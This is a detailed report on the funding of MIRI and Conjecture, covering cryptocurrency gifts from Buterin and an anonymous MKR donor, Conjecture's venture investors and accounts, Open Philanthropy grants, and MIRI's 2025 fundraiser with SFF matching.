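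The largest donation MIRI has received was 3,001 MKR, which it sold for $15,592,829. MKR is a token whose holders vote on how to run MakerDAO, an Ethereum project that issues a stablecoin (a cryptocurrency designed to keep a steady value).

The anonymous donor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million of the gift in each calendar year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5,592,829 became available in 2025. The limit applied to dollars because MIRI had already sold the tokens, so a later fall in the price of MKR could not reduce the yearly allowance. That allowance was between about a third and just under half of MIRI's annual spending in those four years, although MIRI's accounts record the whole gift as income for 2021.

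The donor set this schedule two years before MIRI turned to public advocacy. The money MIRI could spend from the gift in 2023, 2024 and 2025 may have helped pay for its campaign, but was not given in response to it.

MIRI has contradicted itself about who this donor was. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* says that the investor behind the 2021 gift had also given $1.01 million in ether in 2017. But MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* attributes the 2021 gift to an investor who had also given in 2018, and lists a "different" investor for 2017. The second account is more likely, because MIRI listed the 2018 donor as a second Ethereum investor at the time, and the two earlier gifts, of $1.01 million and $1.02 million, would have been easy to confuse. On either account, the donor had already given MIRI about $1 million.

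On May 12, 2021, Buterin gave MIRI 1,050 ether, worth $4,378,159, in what MIRI called a surprise donation. The creators of several joke currencies, including Shiba Inu, had sent him huge amounts of their coins as a publicity stunt, apparently assuming that he would never sell them. At their peak, these coins were worth about $13 billion on paper. The week of the MIRI donation, he began selling some of them and giving others away.

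Secondary sources are unreliable on these gifts. Longterm Wiki's online entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)* credits Buterin with giving about $15 million in ether in 2021. MIRI puts his lifetime donations at $5,411,216, so the entry probably attributes the anonymous donor's gift to him.

### What the same coins were worth in other years

Dividing the value of Buterin's gift by its 1,050 coins gives a price of $4,169.68 per ether. The table shows what the same coins would be worth at other prices. The yearly averages come from MetalCharts, and the prices around the first anniversary of the gift come from Webster's *Ethereum Price in 2022*.

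| Date | Price of one ether | Value of 1,050 ether |
|---|---|---|
| Average for 2020 | $308.00 | $323,400 |
| May 12, 2021 (the gift) | $4,169.68 | $4,378,159 |
| Average for 2021 | $2,779.00 | $2,917,950 |
| May 1, 2022 | $2,827.76 | $2,969,148 |
| June 1, 2022 | $1,823.57 | $1,914,749 |

At ether's average price for 2020, Buterin's coins would have been worth about 7 percent of what MIRI received. The price in May 2020 was probably below that average, because ether rose from about $131 at the start of the year to about $730 at the end. A year after the gift, the coins had lost between about a third and more than half of their value.

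The price of MKR had risen even more. MIRI sold its tokens for an average of $5,195.88 each. Fourteen months before MIRI announced the gift, on March 13, 2020, MKR had been as low as $203.31, according to Mobula, a market data site. At that price the 3,001 tokens would have brought in about $610,000, or 4 percent of the eventual sum. CoinGecko, a similar site, lists a record low of $168.36, which would reduce the figure to about $505,000. MIRI also sold at a good time. By May 12, 2024, the price had fallen to $2,692.65, according to CoinMarketCap's *MKR to USD*, and the same tokens would have been worth $8.1 million, about half of what MIRI got.

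These calculations assume that a donor would have given the same number of coins at any price. Someone who decided to give $4 million would have had to give more coins in a weaker market, if they could still afford to. Buterin may not have owned this ether a year earlier. If he got it by selling the joke currencies, his gift depended on the boom even more than the table suggests.

### Other charities in the same boom

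MIRI received a small part of what Buterin gave away that week. GiveWell, whose co-founder had severely criticized MIRI in 2012, got 13,292 ether, nearly thirteen times as much as MIRI and worth about $55 million at the price MIRI recorded. The Charter Cities Institute, which promotes new cities with their own rules, got 500 ether. MIRI received 7 percent of the ether that went to these three organizations.

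Buterin also gave meme coins nominally worth $1 billion to an Indian Covid relief fund, and about $330 million, mostly in similar coins, to the Methuselah Foundation, an anti-aging charity. The coins' prices fell sharply after people heard that he was getting rid of them, so the charities could not count on receiving the nominal amounts. He also gave the Future of Life Institute its $665 million cryptocurrency donation that year.

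Buterin probably would not have divided his money this way if he had mainly wanted to fund the most frightening forecast. But the amounts are an imperfect guide to his priorities, because GiveWell passes donations on to other charities and can use far larger sums than MIRI could. For MIRI, $4.4 million was more than half of what it spent in any year around that time, and Buterin may have thought that was plenty.

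The poker players had also spread their money across several causes in 2017, of which AI was one. They offered to match donations to MIRI and nine other organizations, and their challenge raised $4.5 million in under three weeks. Donors gave $588,000 to GiveDirectly, which sends cash to people in poverty, and $416,000 to the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat. MIRI's supporters reached its $300,000 matching limit within two weeks.

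Cryptocurrency donations rose across the charitable sector in 2021. The Giving Block, a company that processes such gifts for more than 1,000 charities, handled $69.44 million that year, about 16.6 times as much as in 2020, according to The Daily Hodl, a cryptocurrency news site. Ether overtook bitcoin as the most donated cryptocurrency. Its average price rose about ninefold from 2020 to 2021, so higher prices could explain much of the increase in donations but probably not all of it. The Giving Block may also have signed up more charities.

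MIRI still did unusually well. Its two gifts came to almost $20 million, equal to 29 percent of everything The Giving Block handled for all its charities. Rising prices explain why donors had so much to give that spring, but most charities the size of MIRI, a research institute with a few dozen employees at most, got nothing comparable.

### Why these donors chose MIRI

In early 2014 MIRI asked nearly everyone who had given it more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had found it and why they gave. Of the about 35 people who answered, 21 had first come across MIRI through Yudkowsky's posts on LessWrong or on Overcoming Bias, where he had blogged earlier, and four through his Harry Potter fan fiction. Nearly all gave partly because they thought MIRI's mission was highly important, and about half also mentioned its technical research.

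One donor said in MIRI's *Donor Story #1* (2014) that the decision to give had depended heavily on MIRI's connection to LessWrong. Discussions on the forum had settled the matter by persuading the donor that making AI safe was more urgent than the causes they had cared about before. The donor then read MIRI's papers and checked some facts, mostly as a precaution. Belief in the danger clearly mattered to this person, and probably to most of the other donors, though people can believe in the danger without expecting disaster. These donors formed their views by reading long arguments over time, well before MIRI began its public campaign.

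MIRI also found it very difficult to win donors who had not already spent time around effective altruism, LessWrong or the debate about AI risk, so it tried to bring new contacts into those communities before asking them for money. Under this approach, MIRI could benefit from a boom in any asset its existing readers owned.

A small experiment in 2018 suggests that many of MIRI's supporters owned ether. WeTrust, a cryptocurrency company, ran a matching event for MIRI and 17 other nonprofits, using a formula that Buterin had devised with Glen Weyl and Zoë Hitzig. The formula favors charities with many donors over those with a few rich ones. In its basic form, it adds up the square roots of the individual gifts and squares the total. A single gift of 64 ether scores 64, while 64 gifts of one ether each score 4,096. WeTrust used its own version, and some of MIRI's supporters put a lot of effort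 into working out exactly how it behaved.

MIRI won easily, with 64 qualifying donations totaling about 148 ether. The Lupus Foundation came second, with 22 donations totaling about 24 ether. MIRI received more than 91 percent of the matching money, but the price of ether was so low that the whole event brought it only a little over $31,000. The weak market affected all 18 charities, so it can't explain MIRI's lead. MIRI had more supporters who held ether and were willing to go to some trouble to donate it.

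Personal contact may have influenced Buterin's 2021 gift. He had reportedly been active on LessWrong, and had already given MIRI more than $1 million. That May, several people from online investing groups connected to LessWrong and effective altruism tried to reach him, directly and through people who knew him, to encourage him to donate his unwanted coins. He began giving less than two days after they started discussing the idea. They were unsure how much influence they had, and he may have been planning to donate anyway.

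### Cryptocurrency donors during MIRI's campaign

Buterin seems to have given MIRI almost nothing since it turned to public advocacy in 2023. If alarm had attracted these donors, they should have given more after that turn. He donated over $1 million before May 2021 and about $4.4 million that month, which leaves at most $33,000 of his lifetime total for the next five years. That total would not include anonymous gifts, but he had been happy for MIRI to publicize his earlier ones.

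MIRI's list of donors who have given at least $500,000, including anonymous donors, shows no new cryptocurrency investor between 2021 and 2026. Ether rose above $4,000 in March 2024 and above $4,800 in 2025, so its holders could afford large gifts for much of that time. Evidently, neither a high price nor a more alarming message was enough to produce them. One reason may be that MIRI still had the money from 2021 and wasn't asking for more.

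When MIRI did ask, cryptocurrency prices were falling again. It wrote afterward that the markets had been down for much of the last quarter of 2025, and that this might have reduced giving by cryptocurrency donors, who had supported it substantially in boom years. That is plausible, given what donors told it in 2019. But ether was still worth about $3,000 on January 1, 2026, nearly four times its price at the end of MIRI's record appeal in 2017. Anyone who had held ether since then still had a large gain. If the market kept these holders from giving, the recent fall must have mattered more to them than their gains over eight years.

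In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered MIRI $2.9 million to complete its fundraising goal. The donor was probably the new Ethereum investor whom MIRI lists among its largest donors for 2026, between Buterin's $5.4 million and Tallinn's $1.6 million. Of the large gifts from cryptocurrency holders, this one best fits the idea that alarm attracts money, because a new major donor appeared during the campaign, while the market was weak. MIRI has not published the donor's reasons.

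## Conjecture and its venture capital

Conjecture raised most of its money by selling shares instead of asking for donations. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour started work in London in late 2021 with a team of four, registered the company in March 2022 and announced it a month later.

Leahy and Black had helped found the volunteer collective EleutherAI. In February 2022 it released GPT-NeoX-20B, which it believed was the largest publicly available general-purpose language model. Alfour had run Marigold, a firm of more than 30 people that develops software for the Tezos cryptocurrency. The founders could therefore show investors experience with large models and with running a business, but they had little track record in alignment research.

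### Why it sold shares

Conjecture (2022) said that a for-profit company with products on the market was the best way to reach its goals. Such a company could raise money quickly, and the more investors it attracted, the more easily it could choose ones who supported its mission. Conjecture also hoped to give researchers the security to develop their ideas over several years. Most of Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI lasted two years or less, so a founder who wanted that security had reason to look beyond grants.

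Conjecture's founders said in the comments under *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup* that they had a supermajority of the voting shares and had been very open with investors about never giving up control. The board had one seat, apparently Leahy's, and its holder would have three votes if the board ever grew.

The company had no product yet. It thought it might sell access to useful models, tools for understanding how models work, or some other software. It didn't intend to advance AI capabilities and didn't think it would need to do so to make a profit.

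Conjecture also looked for money from people who cared mainly about safety. In August 2022 it discussed its plans in a private channel with the staff of the FTX Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's grantmaking fund, and about 15 people who could recommend grants from it. In June 2023, two anonymous critics wrote on the EA Forum that Conjecture had tried to raise a large second round from investors sympathetic to effective altruism, had largely failed, and had turned to ordinary venture capital instead. They also said that prominent effective altruist funders had mostly turned the company down or given it much less than it asked for. Conjecture chose equity at the start, but if the critics are right, it later relied on equity partly because it couldn't get enough money from people who shared its concerns.

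### Who invested, and how much

Conjecture named seven backers, "among others":

- Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of GitHub
- Daniel Gross, an investor who co-founded a start-up accelerator
- Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe
- Arthur Breitman, a co-founder of Tezos
- Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI
- Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX

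The list of investors comes from Conjecture itself, and it is unclear how much each person invested. Plural, a venture capital firm, names Ian Hogarth as another investor, but gives no amount and does not make clear whether the money was the firm's or his own.

The anonymous critics estimated that Conjecture had received about $10 million in 2022, mostly from commercial investors. Longterm Wiki's *Conjecture — Total Funding Raised* puts the total at $25 million by the end of that year, but the site's fact check rates the claim "unverifiable". The page the wiki cites advertises Conjecture's technology and contains no financial information.

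The company's accounts suggest that $10 million is too low, at least as a total for 2022 and 2023. *Conjecture Ltd*, a page on the business data site Endole, gives the figures for the end of 2024 and the changes over that year, so the figures for the end of 2023 can be calculated.

| | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | £7.7 million | £2.9 million |
| Total assets | £8.9 million | £4.3 million |
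| Liabilities | £21.1 million | £0.4 million |
| Net assets | −£12.2 million | £4.0 million |
| Employees | 25 | 21 |

Unless its products sold far better than anyone reported, Conjecture must have raised well over $10 million by the end of 2023. It had nearly £8 million (about $10 million at 2022 exchange rates) in the bank at that point, after employing more than 20 people for much of the previous two years and offering salaries it described as competitive with those of the largest technology companies. In 2024, with a slightly smaller staff, its cash fell by £4.8 million.

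The liabilities suggest the same thing. Conjecture owed £21.1 million at the end of 2023 and almost nothing a year later, although it never had enough savings during that year to repay the debt. A likely explanation is that investors had paid in advance for shares. A company may have to record such money as debt until it issues the shares, which clears the debt without a cash payment. In January 2024 Conjecture filed shareholder resolutions and articles of association (a company's governing rules), which would fit a new issue of shares. If the whole £21.1 million came from investors, they had put in about $27 million, close to Longterm Wiki's unverified figure. But Endole gives no reason for the fall, and creditors could also have canceled the debt or new investors could have provided the money to repay it.

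The founders seem to have kept control. British companies must register anyone who holds more than a quarter of their shares or votes, and in January 2026 Endole listed only Leahy. He was also the only director, since Black had resigned from the board in December 2023. The critics believed venture capitalists owned about a third of the company in 2023. Since Endole listed none of them, that third was probably split among several investors.

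### What the shares could be worth

Venture capitalists expect most of their start-ups to fail, and rely on a few big successes to make up for the losses. If they paid $10 million for a third of Conjecture, the whole company would be valued at $30 million. For them to make ten times their money, Conjecture would have to be worth $300 million, or more if it issued further shares. A research group with no product would find it very hard to reach that value.

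Human extinction would wipe out every investment, so Leahy's forecasts alone give an investor no reason to prefer a different AI company, even though they make investing in Conjecture look stranger. An investor who puts the risk of extinction at 90 percent can only compare companies by how they would do if humanity survives.

Conjecture's bigger disadvantage was that it had ruled out some of the most profitable things an AI company can do. It would not try to build the most capable models, and by default it would not publish its models or research. If governments adopted the ban it later called for, it could not change its mind and compete to build the most capable models. But a ban could also help Conjecture, because customers who could not buy superhuman AI might pay for weaker systems that they could inspect and control.

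Conjecture said in its 2022 announcement that it expected AI as capable as humans fairly soon, probably built with current methods, and that it wanted to help solve the alignment problem. It did not estimate the chance of extinction or ask anyone to stop developing such AI, so investors in 2022 were not yet funding a campaign for a ban.

In its June 2023 reply to the anonymous critics, Conjecture said that anyone who wanted to slow the race should push for "a ban on developing superintelligence". It added that without a solution to alignment, the reasonable thing for any organization to do was to stop development. It blamed OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, which it said were building superintelligence because they wanted to, not because investors demanded it. This view was convenient for Conjecture, which had investors of its own, but it was also consistent with its business, since a company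 can oppose superintelligence and still sell ordinary software.

### Cognitive emulation

Conjecture began with three lines of research, which Chin's *Conjecture (org)* lists as new ways of thinking about large language models, methods for working out what happens inside them, and the history and philosophy of alignment. In its best-known early essay, two people publishing together as "janus" argued that a language model is a simulator. Given the opening of a text, the model can continue it in the voice of any character who might plausibly have written it, so a model that sounds helpful in one conversation may sound hostile in another. Both left the company in late 2022.

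That November, Conjecture began moving to a new program called cognitive emulation, which it presented publicly in February 2023. According to a summary reproduced by Longterm Wiki, the goal was to build "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). Conjecture thought it would be much easier to build an AI with known limits than to build a more powerful one and give it the right goals.

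*What is Conjecture's research agenda?*, a short explainer, uses chess as an example, saying that a successful system would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". An ordinary chess program searches through enormous numbers of positions and can find moves no grandmaster would consider. A cognitive emulation would weigh what a strong player weighs, such as an exposed king or a weak pawn. People who know how humans play could follow its reasoning and would have some idea of what it could not do. The same approach might produce an AI that does accounting or writes software in steps a professional could check.

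If it worked, cognitive emulation would also ease the company's conflict between profit and safety. Businesses might pay extra for AI whose decisions they could audit, and the company could make that AI more useful without making it superhuman. But Conjecture kept most of the details private because it feared its ideas would help others build dangerous systems, so outsiders could not tell how it planned to do this. The anonymous critics called the project "incredibly ambitious" and said the company had not answered requests for a concrete research path. Investors may have seen more, but under the secrecy policy only Leahy had access to everything, and even staff did not necessarily know about all of the company's projects.

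### Products and policy

Conjecture released its first product, a speech-to-text service called Verbalize, in early 2023. The critics thought it was easy to use but no more powerful than Whisper, OpenAI's existing free model. Several established companies also sold similar services. The critics estimated that about a third of Conjecture's staff worked on products. The company's accounts did not include sales figures, so it is unclear whether Verbalize made significant money.

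A transcription service poses little danger, but the critics worried about what would happen if one of Conjecture's products succeeded. A competitor could copy the product and run it on a better model. To keep up, Conjecture would have to either train an equally advanced model, and so join the race, or rent one from a company like OpenAI, and so help fund the research it wanted to stop. A product that did not need the best model would avoid this problem, and Conjecture may have hoped that cognitive emulation would provide one.

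Meanwhile, Leahy spent much of his time publicly warning about AI. He talked to British policymakers, journalists and podcast hosts, took part in the first international AI Safety Summit in 2023, and testified before Canada's House of Commons, according to Wikipedia. ControlAI, the campaign group he later joined, grew out of the same circle of people. Conjecture's shareholders helped pay for this work whether or not they agreed with it, because Leahy was also running the company and the founders held most of the votes.

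### The anonymous critique

The critics described themselves as experienced in AI safety research and published their critique in a series on AI safety organizations. They said most of Conjecture's public research was of low quality, and that all of it together would not meet the standard of a workshop paper, a short article for a minor academic meeting. They complained that Conjecture's writers rarely made clear how confident they were or what evidence they had, and that they cherry-picked examples. They also thought the company had grown too fast, from four employees to at least 22 in about a year, before anyone knew whether its ideas worked.

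Much of the critique was about Leahy. As a student in 2019, he had claimed to have reproduced OpenAI's language model GPT-2, but his model turned out to be weaker than OpenAI's smallest version. He admitted the mistake publicly. The critics also held him partly responsible for Stability AI, a company that recruited much of its early team from EleutherAI's online community and raised $100 million to develop and release AI models.

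The critics' most serious charge was that Conjecture had presented itself to venture capitalists as much more focused on products than it did to effective altruists. One safety researcher recalled Leahy saying that he would tell investors the company was very interested in products, when its main focus was safety. The critics said that confidentiality prevented them from giving details, so outsiders could not check the story. Conjecture had also stated publicly, where any investor could have read it, that its primary goal was alignment research.

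Conjecture called the critique "a hit piece". It said it could not answer accusations based on private conversations that the critics would not describe, and that much of the material came from its confidential discussions with the FTX Future Fund. The critics replied that more than 90 percent came from public information and their own impressions, but they softened the tone and removed two details. Conjecture agreed that its research output had been weak and pointed out that it had already said so. It thought the real disagreement was about strategy. It had criticized effective altruists for supporting OpenAI and Anthropic, and suspected they were now treating this disagreement as evidence of bad character.

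A researcher who knew current and former staff defended the company in the comments. He had heard that Leahy told investors very directly that he wanted to prevent a catastrophe, and he thought they were unusually sympathetic for investors. The critics stood by their sources and pointed out that Friedman had expressed skepticism about AI safety. Both accounts could be true, since Leahy may have told different investors different things. The researcher also thought it was unfair to judge a company by its early results when it was deliberately making long-shot bets. The critics answered that $10 million and a staff of 20 were a lot to devote to speculation.

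He had a point about at least one of those bets, though the critics were right that the company had little to sell. Lee Sharkey's team at Conjecture had worked on sparse autoencoders, which separate a neural network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Sharkey left after the change of direction, and researchers at the leading AI companies later took up the technique.

They advised donors not to give Conjecture more money until it produced better research and improved its governance, for example by letting an outside board take over the founders' votes once the company reached a certain size. They also worried that its outreach to politicians and the media was "alarmist" and might make the danger seem less credible, though they said they were excited to see more public awareness of the risk. Far more of the critique dealt with their doubts about the research and Leahy's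 trustworthiness than with his tone, so alarm was at most a minor reason for them to oppose funding.

### Open Philanthropy's grants

Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program* lists two small grants from Open Philanthropy to Conjecture. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures' own pages list four, totaling $1,149,083.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
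| October 2022 | $457,380 | London office space and support for MATS, a training program for alignment researchers |
| April 2023 | $245,000 | The London part of the next MATS program |
| May 2023 | $223,569 | Hosting ARENA, a course in machine learning skills for people interested in AI safety |
| June 2025 | $223,134 | A four-week course on securing advanced AI systems, for 20 people |

Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London* shows that the largest grant was for the program's premises and operations. None of the four grants paid for cognitive emulation, Verbalize or Leahy's campaigning. Conjecture was a convenient host in London, where Open Philanthropy wanted courses to be held.

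The grants still show that Open Philanthropy did not avoid Conjecture altogether. It made the last one two years after the anonymous critique, when Leahy was well known for his warnings. If it had been determined to avoid embarrassing people, it could have found another organization to run a four-week course. But the grants were small and restricted, so Open Philanthropy could use Conjecture's help without endorsing its message.

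### From 2023 to 2026

Conjecture's growth slowed in 2023. The critics believed it could not raise enough money for its planned expansion. The company employed fewer people in 2024 than in 2023, so if later investors did put in more money, it did not use that money to grow.

Conjecture had £2.9 million left at the end of 2024, enough to last about seven months at the rate it used cash that year. It was still an active company in January 2026, so it must have cut its costs, found customers or raised more money. Leahy stepped down as chief executive later in 2026, and it is unclear why he left or whether Conjecture is still doing business. He now works for a nonprofit, so he can call for a ban without also having to earn a return for shareholders.

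### What the investors were paying for

Investors probably didn't buy shares in Conjecture to reward alarm about AI. Most of the known investors had committed by April 2022, about a year before Leahy became widely known for his public warnings. Some may have heard him make the same predictions in private, but the public pitch was about research and products.

Hogarth is the only investor whose reasons are public. Plural wrote that there was "a real risk" that a machine more intelligent than people would not share their preferences, so concern about the danger was part of the appeal. Its commercial argument was that customers would prefer safer models, all else being equal, so alignment would become "a key feature of advanced AI systems". An investor could accept that argument while thinking a catastrophe quite unlikely. Bankman-Fried, who was also funding AI safety through grants at the time,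 is the investor most likely to have cared chiefly about the risk.

The founders' record better explains why several of the others invested. Friedman also sponsored EleutherAI, Leahy and Black's earlier project. Breitman had co-founded the cryptocurrency that Alfour's firm worked on, and probably knew him through it. Investors in very young companies often have little to judge except the people, and EleutherAI had shown that these people could train a large model with few resources.

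The market for AI start-ups mattered too, as a comparison with Stability AI suggests. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, said in 2023 that EleutherAI had "basically split into two", with capabilities work going to his company and alignment work to Conjecture. Investors gave Stability AI $100 million, between four and ten times as much as they seem to have given Conjecture. Stability AI had a popular image generator and Conjecture had nothing comparable, so Conjecture's concern for safety can't explain the whole difference. But investors who wanted to back EleutherAI's talent could choose between the two companies, and they put much more money into the one that wasn't warning about the dangers of AI.

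## MIRI's turn to public advocacy and the money that followed, 2022 to 2026

MIRI's leaders grew much more pessimistic several years before they sought money for a public campaign. In December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that the research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. They spent the next two years looking for a better plan, while MIRI supported some smaller research projects and debated the danger with others in the field. In late 2021 Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and said he saw no way out "through hard work alone".

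On April Fools' Day 2022, Yudkowsky announced a mock MIRI strategy called "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity would not solve the alignment problem and people should try to meet the end with a little more dignity. Readers disagreed about how seriously to take him. One later accused MIRI of a misleading "resignation to death". Another found the post needlessly confusing but thought MIRI was usually candid.

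These were among the bleakest things anyone at MIRI had written. MIRI was not running fundraisers at the time and would not make another formal appeal for more than three years. Gifts in 2021 had filled its reserves, and it was spending less on research. It had little need of donations, which makes it less likely that Yudkowsky was exaggerating to attract them.

### From research to a call for a shutdown

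OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some of MIRI's staff had expected, and made them think that dangerous AI might need few further advances. The public also responded to warnings better than MIRI had expected. In March 2023 Yudkowsky published an article in TIME, "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". He called for an indefinite worldwide ban, enforced by international agreement, on large new training runs, the long computations that produce advanced AI models. According to MIRI, the article was TIME's most visited page for a week.

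More prominent people were starting to say similar things. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who developed deep learning, warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction, and the heads of the leading AI companies signed the Center for AI Safety's short statement on the risk. Malo Bourgon, a longtime MIRI manager, attended a US Senate forum that year where Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened by asking everyone how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. Bourgon became MIRI's chief executive that autumn. When it announced the change, MIRI (2023) said that technical research was "no longer our top priority, at least for the foreseeable future".

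Bourgon set out the new strategy in January 2024. MIRI would try to persuade the major governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, explain the danger to a broad audience, and continue some research. If governments would not agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later if they changed their minds. He thought that policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan he knew of was even less likely to work.

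MIRI summarized its reasoning in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the first since July 2022. It had become more pessimistic about anyone solving the alignment problem in time, but more hopeful, "relatively speaking", that governments would agree to stop frontier AI development for a very long time. Later that year, MIRI (2024) stated its objective as "Shut it Down" in its communications strategy, and said that nothing less than a worldwide shutdown of frontier development would prevent AI from destroying humanity.

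In the January announcement, one of Bourgon's colleagues disagreed with the change, arguing that MIRI was better at research than at politics and should keep a substantial focus on research. The colleague wanted MIRI to give regulators and AI companies stronger technical arguments, ideally based on experiments, and expected influencing the companies to achieve more than new laws over the next few years. Many readers on the EA Forum welcomed the strategy, but one predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would discourage people from technical research. Another asked how confident MIRI could be that a research institute would make a difference in policy.

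### MIRI's doubts about its donors

In its funding update at the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) wrote that it did not know how many of the funders who had supported its alignment research in 2019 would also support its new work on communications and policy. If too few did, it would have to "drastically change" its plans. It asked supporters to donate or say they were interested, partly to judge how quickly to grow.

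But MIRI did not press donors to give. When a reader on the EA Forum complained that MIRI had described its work in too little detail, a member of its communications team agreed. MIRI had spent much of the past year hiring, moving to a larger office and preparing projects it was not ready to announce. The staff member thought donors could reasonably wait for a proper appeal in 2025. Because MIRI was telling donors they could wait, weak giving in 2024 would be poor evidence that they disliked the new message.

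One of the unannounced projects was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025. MIRI's communications team spent the year preparing for the launch. The book reached seventh place on the New York Times nonfiction list, and its endorsers included Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke. Reviewers were divided. Interviews with Yudkowsky and Soares received millions of views, according to MIRI, and several members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking.

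Before the book was published, its authors said they would not "ever see a dime" unless it did dramatically better than they expected. Even after it became a bestseller, MIRI said that producing and promoting it had cost far more than it brought in, and that sales would not provide any net income. Earlier donors, including the anonymous cryptocurrency investor of 2021, had in effect paid for much of the campaign.

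MIRI's reserves also suggest that publicity alone, even from a bestselling book about extinction, brought in little money. MIRI had expected to end 2024 with $16 million. A year later, it forecast that it would spend about $7.1 million in 2025 and end the year with $10 million if it raised nothing more. If both forecasts were about right, donations and investment gains together came to only about $1.1 million in 2025 before the year-end appeal.

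### The December 2025 appeal

MIRI set a fundraising target of $6 million. It wanted reserves of $16 million, enough for two years at its expected 2026 spending of about $8 million, but expected to have $10 million. It thought its 2026 spending could exceed $10 million if it grew quickly. It hoped to raise $4.4 million from donors and the other $1.6 million from a matching grant that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had offered. It also set a stretch target of $10 million.

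In the appeal, *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, MIRI said its communications team had about seven full-time employees, including Yudkowsky and Soares. It wanted to hire more people to follow AI news, measure which arguments worked and keep in touch with allies, but was unsure whether it could afford one or two or many more. Its technical governance team, which studies how governments could enforce a halt, had drafted an international agreement and wanted to turn it into detailed proposals that politicians could use. Of the $8 million budget, about $3.2 million was for outreach, $2.3 million for research (which now included most of the governance work) and $2.6 million for running the organization.

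Donors gave $1,802,437, which unlocked the full $1.6 million match and brought the total to $3,402,437, or 57 percent of the target. By Christmas Eve MIRI had received only $514,853, and donors gave nearly a third of the eventual amount on December 31. MIRI thought many of them had rallied to secure the full match. Its first count in January was just over $1.6 million, almost exactly the amount needed. Year-end tax deadlines probably contributed too, since American charities often receive a lot of money in the last days of December.

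About 350 people gave, and 195 of them were new donors. The new donors gave about $685,000, or 38 percent of the money, averaging roughly $3,500 each. The 155 returning donors gave about twice as much on average. MIRI counted all anonymous donors as one person, so the true number of donors was probably somewhat higher and the true averages a little lower.

MIRI called this its largest fundraiser ever, which is true only if SFF's $1.6 million counts. The December 2017 fundraiser raised $2.5 million, only about $300,000 of it from the poker players who were matching other people's gifts. Donors other than SFF and the poker players gave more in 2017, during the cryptocurrency boom and years before the campaign, than in 2025. The number of donors also hardly changed between 2017 and 2025.

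Although the totals were similar, more than half of the 2025 donors had never given to MIRI before, and many people who had supported its research did not take part. Some may have disliked the new strategy, but MIRI had also gone six years without asking for donations, and in that time people could have lost interest, lost money or found other causes. The new donors are the best evidence in the appeal that the campaign attracted support. But there were fewer than 200 of them after months of publicity, and some may have followed MIRI's research for years without giving.

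### How SFF decides, and how the match worked

SFF holds funding rounds in which organizations apply for money and a group of recommenders compares them. Recommenders estimate how useful each applicant's first dollars would be, and how quickly further dollars would become less useful. A program then simulates how each recommender would divide a budget, by repeatedly giving the next portion to the applicant that recommender thinks would do the most good with it. If a recommender thought MIRI's first $500,000 would do the most good, but that a smaller group's first $100,000 would do more good than an extra $100,000 for MIRI, the program would give MIRI $500,000 and then fund the smaller group. The funder, usually Tallinn, decides how much weight each recommender gets and can adjust the result.

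Recommenders do not have to agree with each other, so an applicant can get money because one or two of them are very enthusiastic about it, as with the averaged votes on Open Philanthropy's committee. This helps an organization as divisive as MIRI. In 2025 there were three groups of recommenders, one for the main round and two for work related to freedom and fairness. An organization's total was the sum of the three groups' recommendations plus an amount based on a "synthetic mean recommender", according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

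SFF's recommenders have little time for each applicant. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), a blogger who has been a recommender three times, wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he worked far more than the required hours in 2025 and still could not seriously investigate every promising application, so he had to rely on rules of thumb. This may benefit a group with a long history and well-known leaders, since recommenders already have an opinion of it. SFF's money reaches MIRI partly through recommenders who already know its work well. Mowshowitz appears on MIRI's list of past contributors, with $25,010, and Habryka, another recommender, runs the forum where Yudkowsky's essays found many of MIRI's early supporters.

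Matching pledges were new in 2025. SFF would match gifts to MIRI one for one until December 31, up to $1.6 million, and keep whatever was left. If the appeal had stopped on Christmas Eve, MIRI would have received about $515,000 from SFF and missed out on the other $1.085 million. Each dollar donated before the limit was reached therefore brought MIRI two dollars in total.

The new donors gave $685,000. Without their gifts, the returning donors would have unlocked only about $1.12 million in matching funds, and MIRI would have lost roughly $480,000 of SFF's money. The new donors therefore brought MIRI about $1.17 million in total, assuming that the returning donors would not have given more to make up the difference.

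SFF's lifetime total on MIRI's list of contributors was $3,372,000 as of April 30, 2026. If that includes the whole match, SFF's earlier grants came to about $1.77 million. Tallinn had also given $1.63 million directly. His direct gifts and SFF's grants add up to about $5 million, not far below what Buterin gave, although not all of SFF's money is his.

MIRI was a small part of what SFF funded. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) reports that SFF allocated $34.33 million in 2025, of which about $29 million was for AI. The match for MIRI was worth between 5 and 6 percent of the AI money. SFF was willing to fund a campaign to shut down frontier AI, but it made its support for MIRI depend on whether other people would give too.

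### The argument over results

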